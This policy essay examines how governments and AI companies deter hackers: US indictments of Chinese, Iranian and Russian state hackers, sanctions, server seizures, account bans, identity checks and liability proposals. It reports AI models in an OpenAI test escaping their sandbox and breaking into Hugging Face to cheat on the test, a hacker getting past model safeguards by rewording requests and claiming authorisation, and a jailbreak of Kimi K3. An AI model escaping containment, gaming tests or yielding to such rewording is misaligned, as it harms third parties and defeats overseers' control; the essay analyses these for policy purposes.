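A ban on ransom payments does nothing to a hacker on a government salary, and foreign police can rarely arrest one who stays at home. Since 2014 the United States has charged such hackers anyway. Prosecutors first have to persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens, that there is probable cause to believe the accused committed a crime. The jury then issues an indictment, a formal accusation to be tested at trial. If the accused live in a country that won't extradite them, the trial usually never happens. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, describe what an indictment can still do:

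- It publishes evidence. Charges against a North Korean programmer in 2018 added a great deal of technical detail to the government's earlier claim that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures.
- It makes travel risky for the accused, who could face arrest in any country that extradites people to the United States.
- It gives the government a basis for seizing servers and domain names, and often for sanctions.
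- It warns other hackers that American investigators can identify people like them by name.

### The 2014 charges and the 2015 agreement

In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398, which Mandiant had exposed the year before. These were the first American charges against state actors for hacking, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. Between 2006 and 2014 the officers allegedly hacked or tried to hack five companies and a trade union to help Chinese competitors. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from the nuclear company Westinghouse while it was building four power plants in China.

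The charges concerned theft for commercial gain, which American officials distinguish from ordinary spying. Prosecutors brought no charges when hackers, probably working for Chinese intelligence, took the records of 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office.

China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). But in September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to give companies an advantage. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with investigations (Rennack and Theohary, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*). On the day the agreement was announced, Obama threatened sanctions if the hacking continued (Associated Press, 2015, *Obama, China's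 Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*).

### Why reported intrusions fell

Security companies then reported a significant drop in Chinese thefts from American companies. At the time, many people gave the indictment much of the credit. James Lewis, a Washington expert on cyber policy, said in November 2015 that the charges had had "an amazing effect in China".

Better concealment could have produced the same drop. Suppose Chinese groups break into 100 companies a year. If they learn to hide better and investigators detect 30 of the break-ins instead of 60, the reported number halves although the hackers are stealing as much as before. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, consider this one of two likely explanations. The other is that Xi cracked down on officials and soldiers who hacked companies without permission, as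 part of his efforts to centralise power and fight corruption.

China was also moving this hacking from the army to its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. *Attribution by Indictment* cites a November 2015 Washington Post report of the move. Thefts may have fallen while the ministry took over, and some researchers blamed the move for the increase that followed in late 2017 and early 2018.

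Some of these explanations are consistent with the indictment having had an effect. China may have given the work to somebody else partly because army officers had been publicly named, and hackers who have to hide better probably get less done. But if Xi wanted to stop unauthorised hacking anyway, the indictment may have done very little. The American threat of sanctions could also have mattered more than the charges, and nobody outside the Chinese government can separate these causes with the evidence available.

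It is much clearer that the effect didn't last. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of the Chinese company Boyusec, after China gave "no meaningful response" to their request for help. In December 2018 they charged two more hackers over a twelve-year campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. The American government then accused China of breaking the agreement, and twelve allies publicly condemned China's behaviour.

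### The dispute over indictments

Goldsmith and Williams call the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure", at least judged by the public record and its stated aims. They argue mainly that the costs to China are tiny compared with what it gains. If a hacker would accept the loss of foreign travel for an extra $100,000, China could fully compensate all five officers for $500,000, while they put the commercial benefits of the stolen secrets in the billions.

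Critics also argue that indictments can make things worse, because a government that announces huge thefts and then punishes almost nobody shows other countries that it is poorly defended and unwilling to retaliate. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* repeated this criticism in 2020, after prosecutors charged Chinese hackers with one of the largest thefts of personal data on record.

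Hinck and Maurer counted 24 cases between 2014 and 2019, with charges against 93 foreigners. Seven cases concerned Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. Police had arrested only 6% of the people charged. Hinck and Maurer agree that charges don't appear to harm foreign governments enough to make them stop hacking, so the two sides disagree more about the other uses of charges than about deterrence.

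Hinck and Maurer argue that charges can also help victims, defenders and allies. American banks had pressed for a public response to Iranian attacks on their websites, and an indictment in 2016 gave them one. In October 2018 the United States charged seven Russian military intelligence officers as part of a joint announcement with allies. Investigative journalists then used the published names to find 305 of the officers' likely colleagues in a vehicle registration database, which probably made the agency's work harder.

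Hinck and Maurer compare this approach, which they call "persistent enforcement", to police work against organised crime, which reduces what offenders gain and catches some of them but isn't expected to end the crime. They also warn that indictments may bring diminishing returns if prosecutors keep announcing charges that lead to nothing, and that they could reveal how American intelligence gathers its evidence.

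The two papers raise opposite concerns about appearing weak. Goldsmith and Williams think that charging hackers without punishing them invites more attacks, whereas Hinck and Maurer report the worry that not charging them would suggest that the United States tolerates what they do. Both are plausible guesses about what foreign officials infer, but neither paper has direct evidence.

Goldsmith and Williams are right that indictments failed to stop a government with a lot to gain, but that is a demanding test for a measure that mostly affects individuals. A contractor who has foreign customers or likes to travel abroad could lose a great deal when named by prosecutors, while an army officer whose career, family and savings are all in China loses little.

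### Arrests abroad

Six per cent of 93 is five or six people. Most of those arrested had left their own country or lived outside it. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese aerospace businessman who had told military hackers which files to steal, weeks after the 2014 indictment. Chinese officials reportedly took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers. Canada also arrested Karim Baratov, a hired hacker who had helped Russian intelligence officers. He was later sentenced to five years. Police in Los Angeles arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese hacker, in 2017.

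Even intelligence officers sometimes risk arrest by traveling abroad. In 2018 Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, to the United States, though for stealing trade secrets by means other than hacking. In April of that year, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to spy on the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Dutch expelled the four, who had diplomatic passports, and the United States had no charges ready to support an extradition request.

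Hackers can remain at risk of arrest for years. In a more recent case, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in July 2025 over hacking that had allegedly ended in June 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, he worked for a Shanghai company and took orders from the Ministry of State Security. He allegedly stole COVID-19 research and took part in HAFNIUM, a campaign that compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. Italy extradited him in April 2026. Cluley (2026) reports in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* that he pleaded not guilty and says the police have the wrong man. His co-defendant is still at large.

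Prosecutors made the charges against Xu public only after his arrest, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*. The purposes of an indictment can conflict. Announcing the charges publishes the evidence and embarrasses the foreign government, but it also gives the accused a reason not to travel. Keeping them secret makes an arrest more likely but warns nobody in the meantime. Secret charges may still deter in the long run, because hackers who have never been named can't be sure that it is safe to travel abroad. An FBI official said after the extradition that other contractors "face the same risk".

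Governments can also waive punishment for political reasons. Turkey arrested Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian, and extradited him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty to hacking an American engineering company. President Obama then pardoned him as part of negotiations with Iran.

### Contractors who sell to the state

In March 2025 the United States charged twelve Chinese nationals, eight of them employees of the company i-Soon. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* alleges that i-Soon billed between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of China's police and intelligence ministries. Its revenue ran to tens of millions of dollars.

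Some bureaus ordered attacks on particular people, such as critics of the Chinese government. In other cases i-Soon stole data and then looked for a buyer. Contractors who work this way attack more widely than a ministry would, because they don't know in advance what will sell, and they offer other customers what the government doesn't want.

Two of the twelve were police officers, and two were freelance hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. Along with the charges, American authorities seized i-Soon's main website and the freelancers' servers, sanctioned Zhou and his company (they had already sanctioned Yin), and offered rewards of up to $10 million for information on the i-Soon defendants. In 2018 Goldsmith and Williams had complained that the government was not using sanctions against Chinese hackers, so the policy had moved some way towards what they wanted, though all twelve were at large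 when the charges were announced.

#### QScan and QTRouter

Authorities can also seize the tools a contractor has built. On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms run by a group called QTFY. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could attack them, while QTRouter hid the attackers' locations by routing their traffic through other people's devices. The group's targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate, according to The Hacker News (2026).

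The hacking group QTFY belongs to a Nanjing company founded in 2018, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a US advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force. Its staff include former soldiers, and it does business with units of the Ministry of State Security. On one day in 2024, the group's QScan system processed over two million tasks. In May 2024, the group stole data from more than 300 organisations.

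The advisory lists 23 examples of the group's activity, including eight failed attempts to break in. These failures evidently did it very little harm, since it was still trying in June 2026. One of its email accounts received a complaint from a sensitive American facility in November 2019, almost seven years before the seizure.

Uren (2026) explains in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the platforms were vulnerable because their software contained fixed domain names, which a court could order seized. This weakness is probably temporary, since the group had already moved parts of both platforms to new domains by December 2025 and so knew how to do it again.

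This was the third network supporting Chinese state espionage that the United States had disrupted since December 2023. Another, run by a Beijing company, consisted of more than 200,000 consumer devices. The first operation targeted the KV botnet, and a sister network more than doubled in size afterward. That looks like displacement, though the sister network might have grown anyway. Uren describes the pattern as a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle" but still thinks the networks are worth disrupting.

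### When being named is an honour

Sanctions work against ransomware groups largely because they deter law-abiding victims from paying ransoms. They don't deter a state hacker's employer from paying the hacker, and the employer may even see them as proof of good work. Hamid Kashfi, a researcher who specialises in Iranian hacking, told Uren that people in Iran had viewed being named in American sanctions as a "stamp of approval", and that some hackers had received rewards for it.

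In Becker's formula, this can make the penalty f negative. If a hacker would pay $5,000 to keep the freedom to travel but gets a promotion worth $20,000, being named leaves them $15,000 better off. Identifying more hackers would then encourage hacking. Kashfi's remark is one expert's account without numbers, so it doesn't show how common such rewards are.

One Iranian hacker's record suggests that being named doesn't end a career. Prosecutors charged Behzad Mesri in 2017 with hacking the television company HBO and demanding $6 million. The Treasury sanctioned him in 2018 and again in 2019. In August 2026 it sanctioned him once more, as one of six hackers for Iran's intelligence ministry, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026). Prosecutors had indicted five of the six the week before as alleged members of the Mabna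 Institute. In 2018, they had charged nine other people over the institute's hacking.

The Treasury's accusation that two of the sanctioned hackers had robbed an Iranian telecoms company was a new tactic. Kashfi thought the claim was probably new to their employers and could cause friction. If so, the Iranian government might punish them in ways the United States can't. It would first have to believe the accusation, which was uncorroborated and appeared in the middle of a 5,300-word press release. The tactic is also limited to hackers who cheat their own side, but contractors and freelancers who hack for profit have plenty of opportunities to do that.

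### Helpers inside the United States

North Korea earns money by placing its programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. An American employer sends the new worker a laptop, so somebody in the United States has to receive it, plug it in and install software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. A home with several of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

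In October 2026, American authorities charged 14 people, arrested two and searched more than 40 homes in Texas, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). Two of the accused are American citizens and ten are in China. They allegedly held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million. An Ohio man named but not charged in the indictment allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names.

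Americans who host laptops at home for North Korean remote workers can go to prison like any other fraudster. They do it for money, so the threat of arrest should deter them about as much as it deters invoice fraudsters, and arresting them doesn't depend on diplomatic relations with North Korea.

However, the scheme has survived several indictments since 2024. North Korean workers now pay Americans to attend job interviews and take drug tests for them. They look for people who are short of money. Some have hired freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work. CrowdStrike, which helped the investigators, expects the Texas operation to have a limited effect, mostly in the area where it took place. As long as new recruits are easy to find, arrests will make the scheme harder to run but won't end it. The authorities could perhaps do more by warning likely recruits, as British police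 warned teenagers who searched for booters.

### Who is within reach

| Who | Example | What American authorities can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officers | The five members of Unit 61398 | Publish their names and evidence, make travel risky | Their government pays and protects them |
| Contractors | i-Soon, QTFY, Xu Zewei | Arrest them abroad, seize their servers, sanction their companies | They can stay at home or start another company |
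| Helpers in cooperating countries | Hosts of laptop farms | Search their homes, arrest and try them | Others will take their place for money |
| Companies with business abroad | Huawei | Put the company on trial, threaten its foreign trade | Cases take years, and the government needs proof that will stand up in court |

In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and sanctions violations, and acquitted it of racketeering and obstruction of justice (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal. The case shows that prosecutors can take a large foreign company to trial if it has reason to defend itself, although the case was not about state-sponsored hacking.

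Most hacking contractors have much less to defend. Boyusec disbanded a month after prosecutors announced the charges against its employees, who could presumably find work elsewhere. A company can also use a trial to its advantage, because its lawyers can appear in court without exposing any employee to arrest. Concord Management and Consulting, a Russian company, fought charges connected with interference in the 2016 American election. The Justice Department eventually dropped its case against two Russian companies. *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) calls this a new challenge to the American strategy.

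### If a state needs fewer hackers

AI could reduce the number of people whom prosecutors can charge. The 2014 US indictment of five Chinese military officers accused three of breaking into networks and two of supporting them by managing domain accounts and, in one case, testing fraudulent emails. An AI agent could now do much of that support work, so the same operation might need only three officers. This is an inference from what agents can do, since no public data show whether state hacking teams have become smaller.

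A smaller team also has fewer members who might travel, talk to an informant or post photographs of the office online. If each member has a 6% chance of arrest, a team of 20 would lose an average of 1.2 people to arrest and a team of five would lose 0.3. Losing one person would hurt the team of five more, unless AI also makes it easier to train a replacement.

The remaining people might be harder to convict. The 2014 indictment attributed specific acts to individual officers, such as sending a fraudulent email to employees of U.S. Steel. If an AI agent chose the recipient and wrote the email, prosecutors would have to show what its user had told it to do. The AI provider's logs could establish that, unless they are in China and prosecutors cannot obtain them.

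Cheaper attacks could make contractors either harder or easier to deter. Suppose each attempt to break into an inbox costs a contractor $1,000 in labour, and one in 20 produces something a bureau will buy. Each sale then costs $20,000 to produce, so the contractor loses money if the inbox sells for $10,000. If an agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, each sale costs only $1,000, and stealing first and finding a buyer later becomes profitable. More small companies and freelancers might then enter the business, including students like the two in Hunan whom Anthropic identified. Many of them would have less state protection than an army officer and more to lose from a travel ban.

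A bureau with a capable AI agent might not need a contractor. The contractor i-Soon was already training police officers to hack for themselves. If ministries bring the work back in-house, it will be done by government employees, whom foreign police can almost never arrest, though they can sometimes arrest contractors.

AI is less likely to replace the outside services these operations depend on. Paganini (2026), in *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*, points out that state-backed attackers can now use commercial proxy services and rented servers instead of building everything themselves. QTFY leased most of QScan's servers outside China, where foreign authorities have a better chance of seizing them. A North Korean programmer can use AI to write code or prepare for an interview, but someone still has to keep the laptop in an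 American home and take the drug test in person. Operations that use closed AI models also depend on the company that runs the model, which can cut them off without waiting for an indictment.

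## Account bans, identity checks and liability at AI companies

An AI company can close a customer's account in minutes, faster than police can act. But losing an account is a mild penalty, because the customer can usually open another.

A ban works like a tax on misuse. If a replacement account costs R and lasts for N tasks before the company closes it, bans add R/N to the cost of each task. A $50 account that lasts 500 tasks adds 10 cents per task. If each task has a chance d of triggering a ban, an account lasts 1/d tasks on average, so the tax is R × d. It doubles if either the price of an account or the chance of a ban doubles.

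| Cost of a replacement account | Tasks before a ban | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 500 | 2 cents |
| $50 | 500 | 10 cents |
| $50 | 50 | $1 |
| $200 | 50 | $4 |

The invoice fraudster's emails bring in an average of $2 each. If each email takes one task, a 10-cent tax makes little difference, and a $1 tax roughly halves the profit. The $4 tax makes the fraud unprofitable, but to raise the tax from 10 cents to $4, the company has to make accounts four times as expensive and catch misuse ten times as fast. Pharmacy spam earned so little per email that even a 2-cent tax would have ended it.

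### Making accounts more expensive

A banned user can easily open a new account if the company accepts any email address and any payment card. If the company asks for a passport, the user needs somebody else's identity to come back. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, so most honest customers never have to show a document. It bans the accounts of users who don't provide proof.

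Criminals can get past identity checks. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks opened verified accounts in bulk on currency exchanges and online marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks, which it then exploited. An identity check therefore raises the price of an account to roughly that of a stolen identity, and the person whose identity was stolen may be the one who gets banned.

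Many of the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's cases used virtual cards, which are easy to create and discard. Refusing virtual cards would make such accounts more expensive, but it would also shut out honest people who use the cards for privacy.

Shared ban lists stop offenders from using one identity at several companies. If a $50 identity works at five companies, each account costs the offender $10. If a ban at one company applied at all five, the offender would get only one account's worth of misuse for the $50. But if one company mistakenly banned an honest customer, that customer would lose access to all five. Anthropic already tells other AI companies about particular cases. AI companies have also sought an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Senator Josh Hawley rejected the idea at a hearing on 30 September 2026, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate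 subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. It isn't clear whether a shared ban list would need such an exemption.

Governments could also require agents to carry identification. A bill in the House of Representatives would have the US standards agency write standards for identifying AI agents and the people behind them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, so offenders could ignore them, but network owners could still use them to treat unidentified agents with more suspicion.

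### Catching misuse sooner

Faster detection is hard because hackers and security testers ask for much the same things. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests, stressed that the work was authorised and carried on. Even if every flag had led to a ban and every new account had cost $50, the bans would have cost the hacker less than 50 cents a session.

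A company that makes its abuse detector more sensitive will also flag more honest customers. Suppose a service has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are abusers, and its detector flags 90% of the abusers and 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 900 abusers and about 5,000 honest customers. Banning everyone flagged would be unfair to most of them. If the company instead asks them for identification and 95% of the honest customers provide it, about 250 honest customers lose access.

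Safeguards against misuse can also block defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face asked leading American models to help analyse the intrusion, their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

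Some AI companies give approved users more freedom, an arrangement known as trusted access. A hospital's security team, for example, could verify its identity once and then ask questions that the company refuses to answer for unverified users. This helps established organisations more than independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

### Fraudulent accounts that copied Claude

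The best public evidence on bans comes from companies that copied Anthropic's models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic doesn't allow competitors to distill Claude. In September 2026 it accused seven Chinese AI developers of doing so through fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude. Anthropic's figures for some campaigns are detailed enough to estimate how much a ban would cost per exchange. The last column assumes an illustrative cost of $50 per account.

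| Accused company | Exchanges counted | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | 56 | 90 cents |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | 270 | 19 cents |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | 2,800 | 1.8 cents |
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million on the peak day | over 3,500 | 860 | 5.8 cents |

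The true cost was probably lower, because the accounts may have made exchanges outside the periods counted. If Alibaba's accounts had kept up their peak rate for 30 days, the added cost would have been 0.2 cents per exchange.

Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba had a second pool ready and quickly moved its traffic there. At $50 each, the lost accounts would have cost about $250,000, a small sum for a large company developing a leading model. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. That should make it harder to hold accounts in reserve, but the abuse continues while Anthropic investigates.

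Making the model less useful to the copier seems to have worked better in one case. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because it considered their safeguards weaker. One company's enforcement can therefore push abusers to its competitors.

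These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and copying hurts its business. But American security agencies share the concern and published a joint advisory on the practice in the same week, as Otto (2026) notes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

### Stolen keys

An offender who steals a customer's API key doesn't need to open an account. Anthropic says that thieves gain loot, compute and cover, meaning they can sell the key, run attacks at the owner's expense and leave the owner looking responsible.

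Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The Russian-speaking group that opened verified accounts in bulk switched to a victim's keys as soon as it stole them. It later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model, and its software stole the buyers' Claude credentials for resale.

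Identity checks don't stop someone from using a stolen API key, because the key's rightful owner has already passed them. Banning the account also hurts the owner, who may run a shop or a hospital service on the same key. The company can cancel the key and issue a new one, but the thief may have others ready.

Who pays for the use of a stolen key affects who tries to prevent theft. If the owner has to pay, the owner has a good reason to guard the key and set a spending limit, but the AI company has less reason to look for theft because the thief's use adds to its revenue. If the company refunds the owner, those incentives reverse. The company can compare a customer's traffic with its usual pattern, and the owner decides where to store the key. Splitting the loss would give both a reason to act.

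### How long to keep records

Some business customers use AI models under a zero-data-retention agreement, so the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic describes a platform that used such a service to hide its users' requests. The platform served researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate, including some who worked on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

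Anthropic concludes that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to customers whose legitimacy they can check, and should retain enough data to detect misuse. Keeping this data also allows police to request it for later investigations.

Storing requests can harm honest users. A law firm may be unable to send a client's documents to a company that stores them, and hackers or repressive governments can get hold of stored requests. Keeping only account, payment and timing records would expose less. Anthropic uses such metadata to find networks of fraudulent accounts, but metadata wouldn't reveal that a customer who looks like an ordinary biologist is working on a dangerous virus.

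### Suing the abusers

AI companies can also sue people who misuse their services. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected customer credentials that had leaked online, used them to access AI services and altered what the services would do. They then resold this access, along with instructions for making harmful content, including intimate images of celebrities.

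The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. Once the lawsuit became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the defendant in Iran controlled the website, the source code and stolen keys.

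A company can file a civil lawsuit without knowing the defendants' names or waiting for the police, and it needs less proof than a prosecutor. But a lawsuit can't send anyone to prison, and the company is unlikely to collect much of an American damages award from a defendant in Iran. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

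Microsoft says the case had a "powerful deterrent impact" on the network's members. The messages show that they were worried and distrusted one another, much as LockBit's partners did after the police took over its systems, but not that anyone stopped. Microsoft published no figures on misuse before and after the seizure.

### The limit that open-weight models set

A ban can't stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own computer. This limits how much the tax on closed models can reduce an offender's profit. If an offender makes $10 per task with the best closed model and $7 with the best open-weight one, any tax above $3 per task makes them switch, so their profit never falls below $7.

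For many crimes, the gap between closed and open-weight models may already be small. Uren thinks the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally. Account bans should matter most for attacks that require the newest closed models, during the roughly four to seven months before open-weight models catch up.

In July 2026 the American government threatened to act against the makers of Chinese models. A White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions or use the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. Beijing was reportedly considering its own export controls on new open-weight models.

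The case for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can recall them after release and users can quickly remove their safeguards. 葉 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the British security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged governments not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and make AI more transparent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

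Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for the defenders' argument. An American ban on using GLM 5.2 would have stopped the company but not a criminal who already had a copy, so bans on use would mainly restrict people who obey the law.

Restrictions on release are more promising, because they could keep the next model out of criminals' hands for a while. China is better placed to impose them than the United States. American sanctions could reduce a Chinese developer's income, but the developer might still publish its models. Stopping distillation might not slow these developers much either. Uren cites an OpenAI strategist and an independent researcher who both doubt that distillation explains how good the Chinese models are.

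In June, Uren called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". A month later, he expected frequent releases of highly capable open models to end soon, because neither government would tolerate them for long. If that happens, criminals could still use the old models, but the newest would be harder to get and bans would become more effective.

### Who should pay for the damage

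If the offender is out of reach, a court can make somebody else pay. The law sometimes puts this duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if that party didn't intend the harm. Suppose misuse of a company's model costs other people $10 million a year. The company could prevent half of that by spending $1 million on monitoring, while the victims would have to spend $8 million to prevent the same amount. If the company owes the victims nothing, it has no financial reason to pay for monitoring, and the victims won't spend $8 million to save $5 million, so neither prevents the damage.

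Under a negligence rule, the company pays for damage only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it spends the $1 million to avoid a bill for $10 million, and the victims bear the other $5 million of damage. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the damage its product causes, however careful it was. It still spends the $1 million, but the remaining $5 million now falls on the company, which has to charge its customers more. The higher price discourages some use of the model.

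Who can most easily prevent harm depends on the offence. A bookkeeper can stop a fake invoice with a two-minute phone call, but would have less reason to make the call if an AI company fully compensated the loss. An AI company can spot one account attacking a hundred networks more easily than the victims can. On 13 November 2026, a White House task force urged regulators to be lenient for at least 12 months with organisations that suffer AI-powered attacks (Uren, 2026, *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*). The task force argued that standards written before such attacks may be out of date and that punishment discourages victims from reporting.

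Liability for misuse can also make a company refuse too many requests. Suppose it earns $1 for answering each of 100 security questions. One answer helps a criminal do $10,000 of damage, while the other 99 are worth $200 each to honest users. Answering them all does more good than harm, but under strict liability the company would have to charge over $100 a question or refuse them all. It would owe nothing for refusing to help a victim like Hugging Face.

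### When nobody intended the break-in

American hacking law can deal with a person who tells an AI agent to break into a network. A federal appeals court's position, as summarized in the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), is that an agent can't violate that law but its user might. The law is much less clear about an agent that decides to break in by itself. Sokhansanj writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that the law assumes a human intended the intrusion, and that Congress may need to act.

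The attack on Hugging Face raised this problem. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to have almost no internet access. The models found a weakness in its one link to the outside, escaped on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face two days later to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to do so.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. One provision covers people who cause damage recklessly, by ignoring a known risk. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue that this provision could apply to a company that disabled a capable model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside systems. They cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread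 across university and government computers and did damage without further instructions.

The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* explains the weakness in this argument. Even the recklessness provision requires intentional access, and only the damage may be reckless. Morris released his program onto other people's computers on purpose, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its models contained. The post's reading seems closer to the wording of the law, though no court has decided the question.

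Other lawyers are sceptical about a prosecution. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told a reporter that a company would have to be at least reckless, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Above the Law, a legal news site, points out that AI companies routinely remove safeguards to test what a model can do. But Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that a lawyer at the software company Ivanti compared such companies to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage.

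The same gap could help people who misuse AI on purpose. A fraudster might tell an agent to "find out who supplies this company", let it decide to break into the company's network, and then deny having intended a break-in. If the law excuses vague instructions, offenders have a reason to give them. Provider logs might show that the fraudster saw an earlier break-in and ran the agent again, which would make the denial much harder to believe.

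### Proposals for new liability

Victims can already sue under the hacking law, but they may not want to. Hugging Face, for example, partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, thinks this was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Private lawsuits may therefore put little pressure on large AI companies. State governments have begun to look into the incidents, and Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under the state's consumer-protection laws.

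Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both agents' operators and their developers liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Another bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over harm as they can over a faulty car. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the Senate hearing that strict liability should apply to deaths and serious injuries. Slabe proposes a new crime of failing to prevent harm, modelled on a British law about corporate fraud.

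| Proposal | When the developer is liable |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| AI LEAD Act | It failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Ohm's proposal | An AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious injury |
| Slabe's proposal | Its AI causes serious harm, unless it proves it took reasonable precautions |

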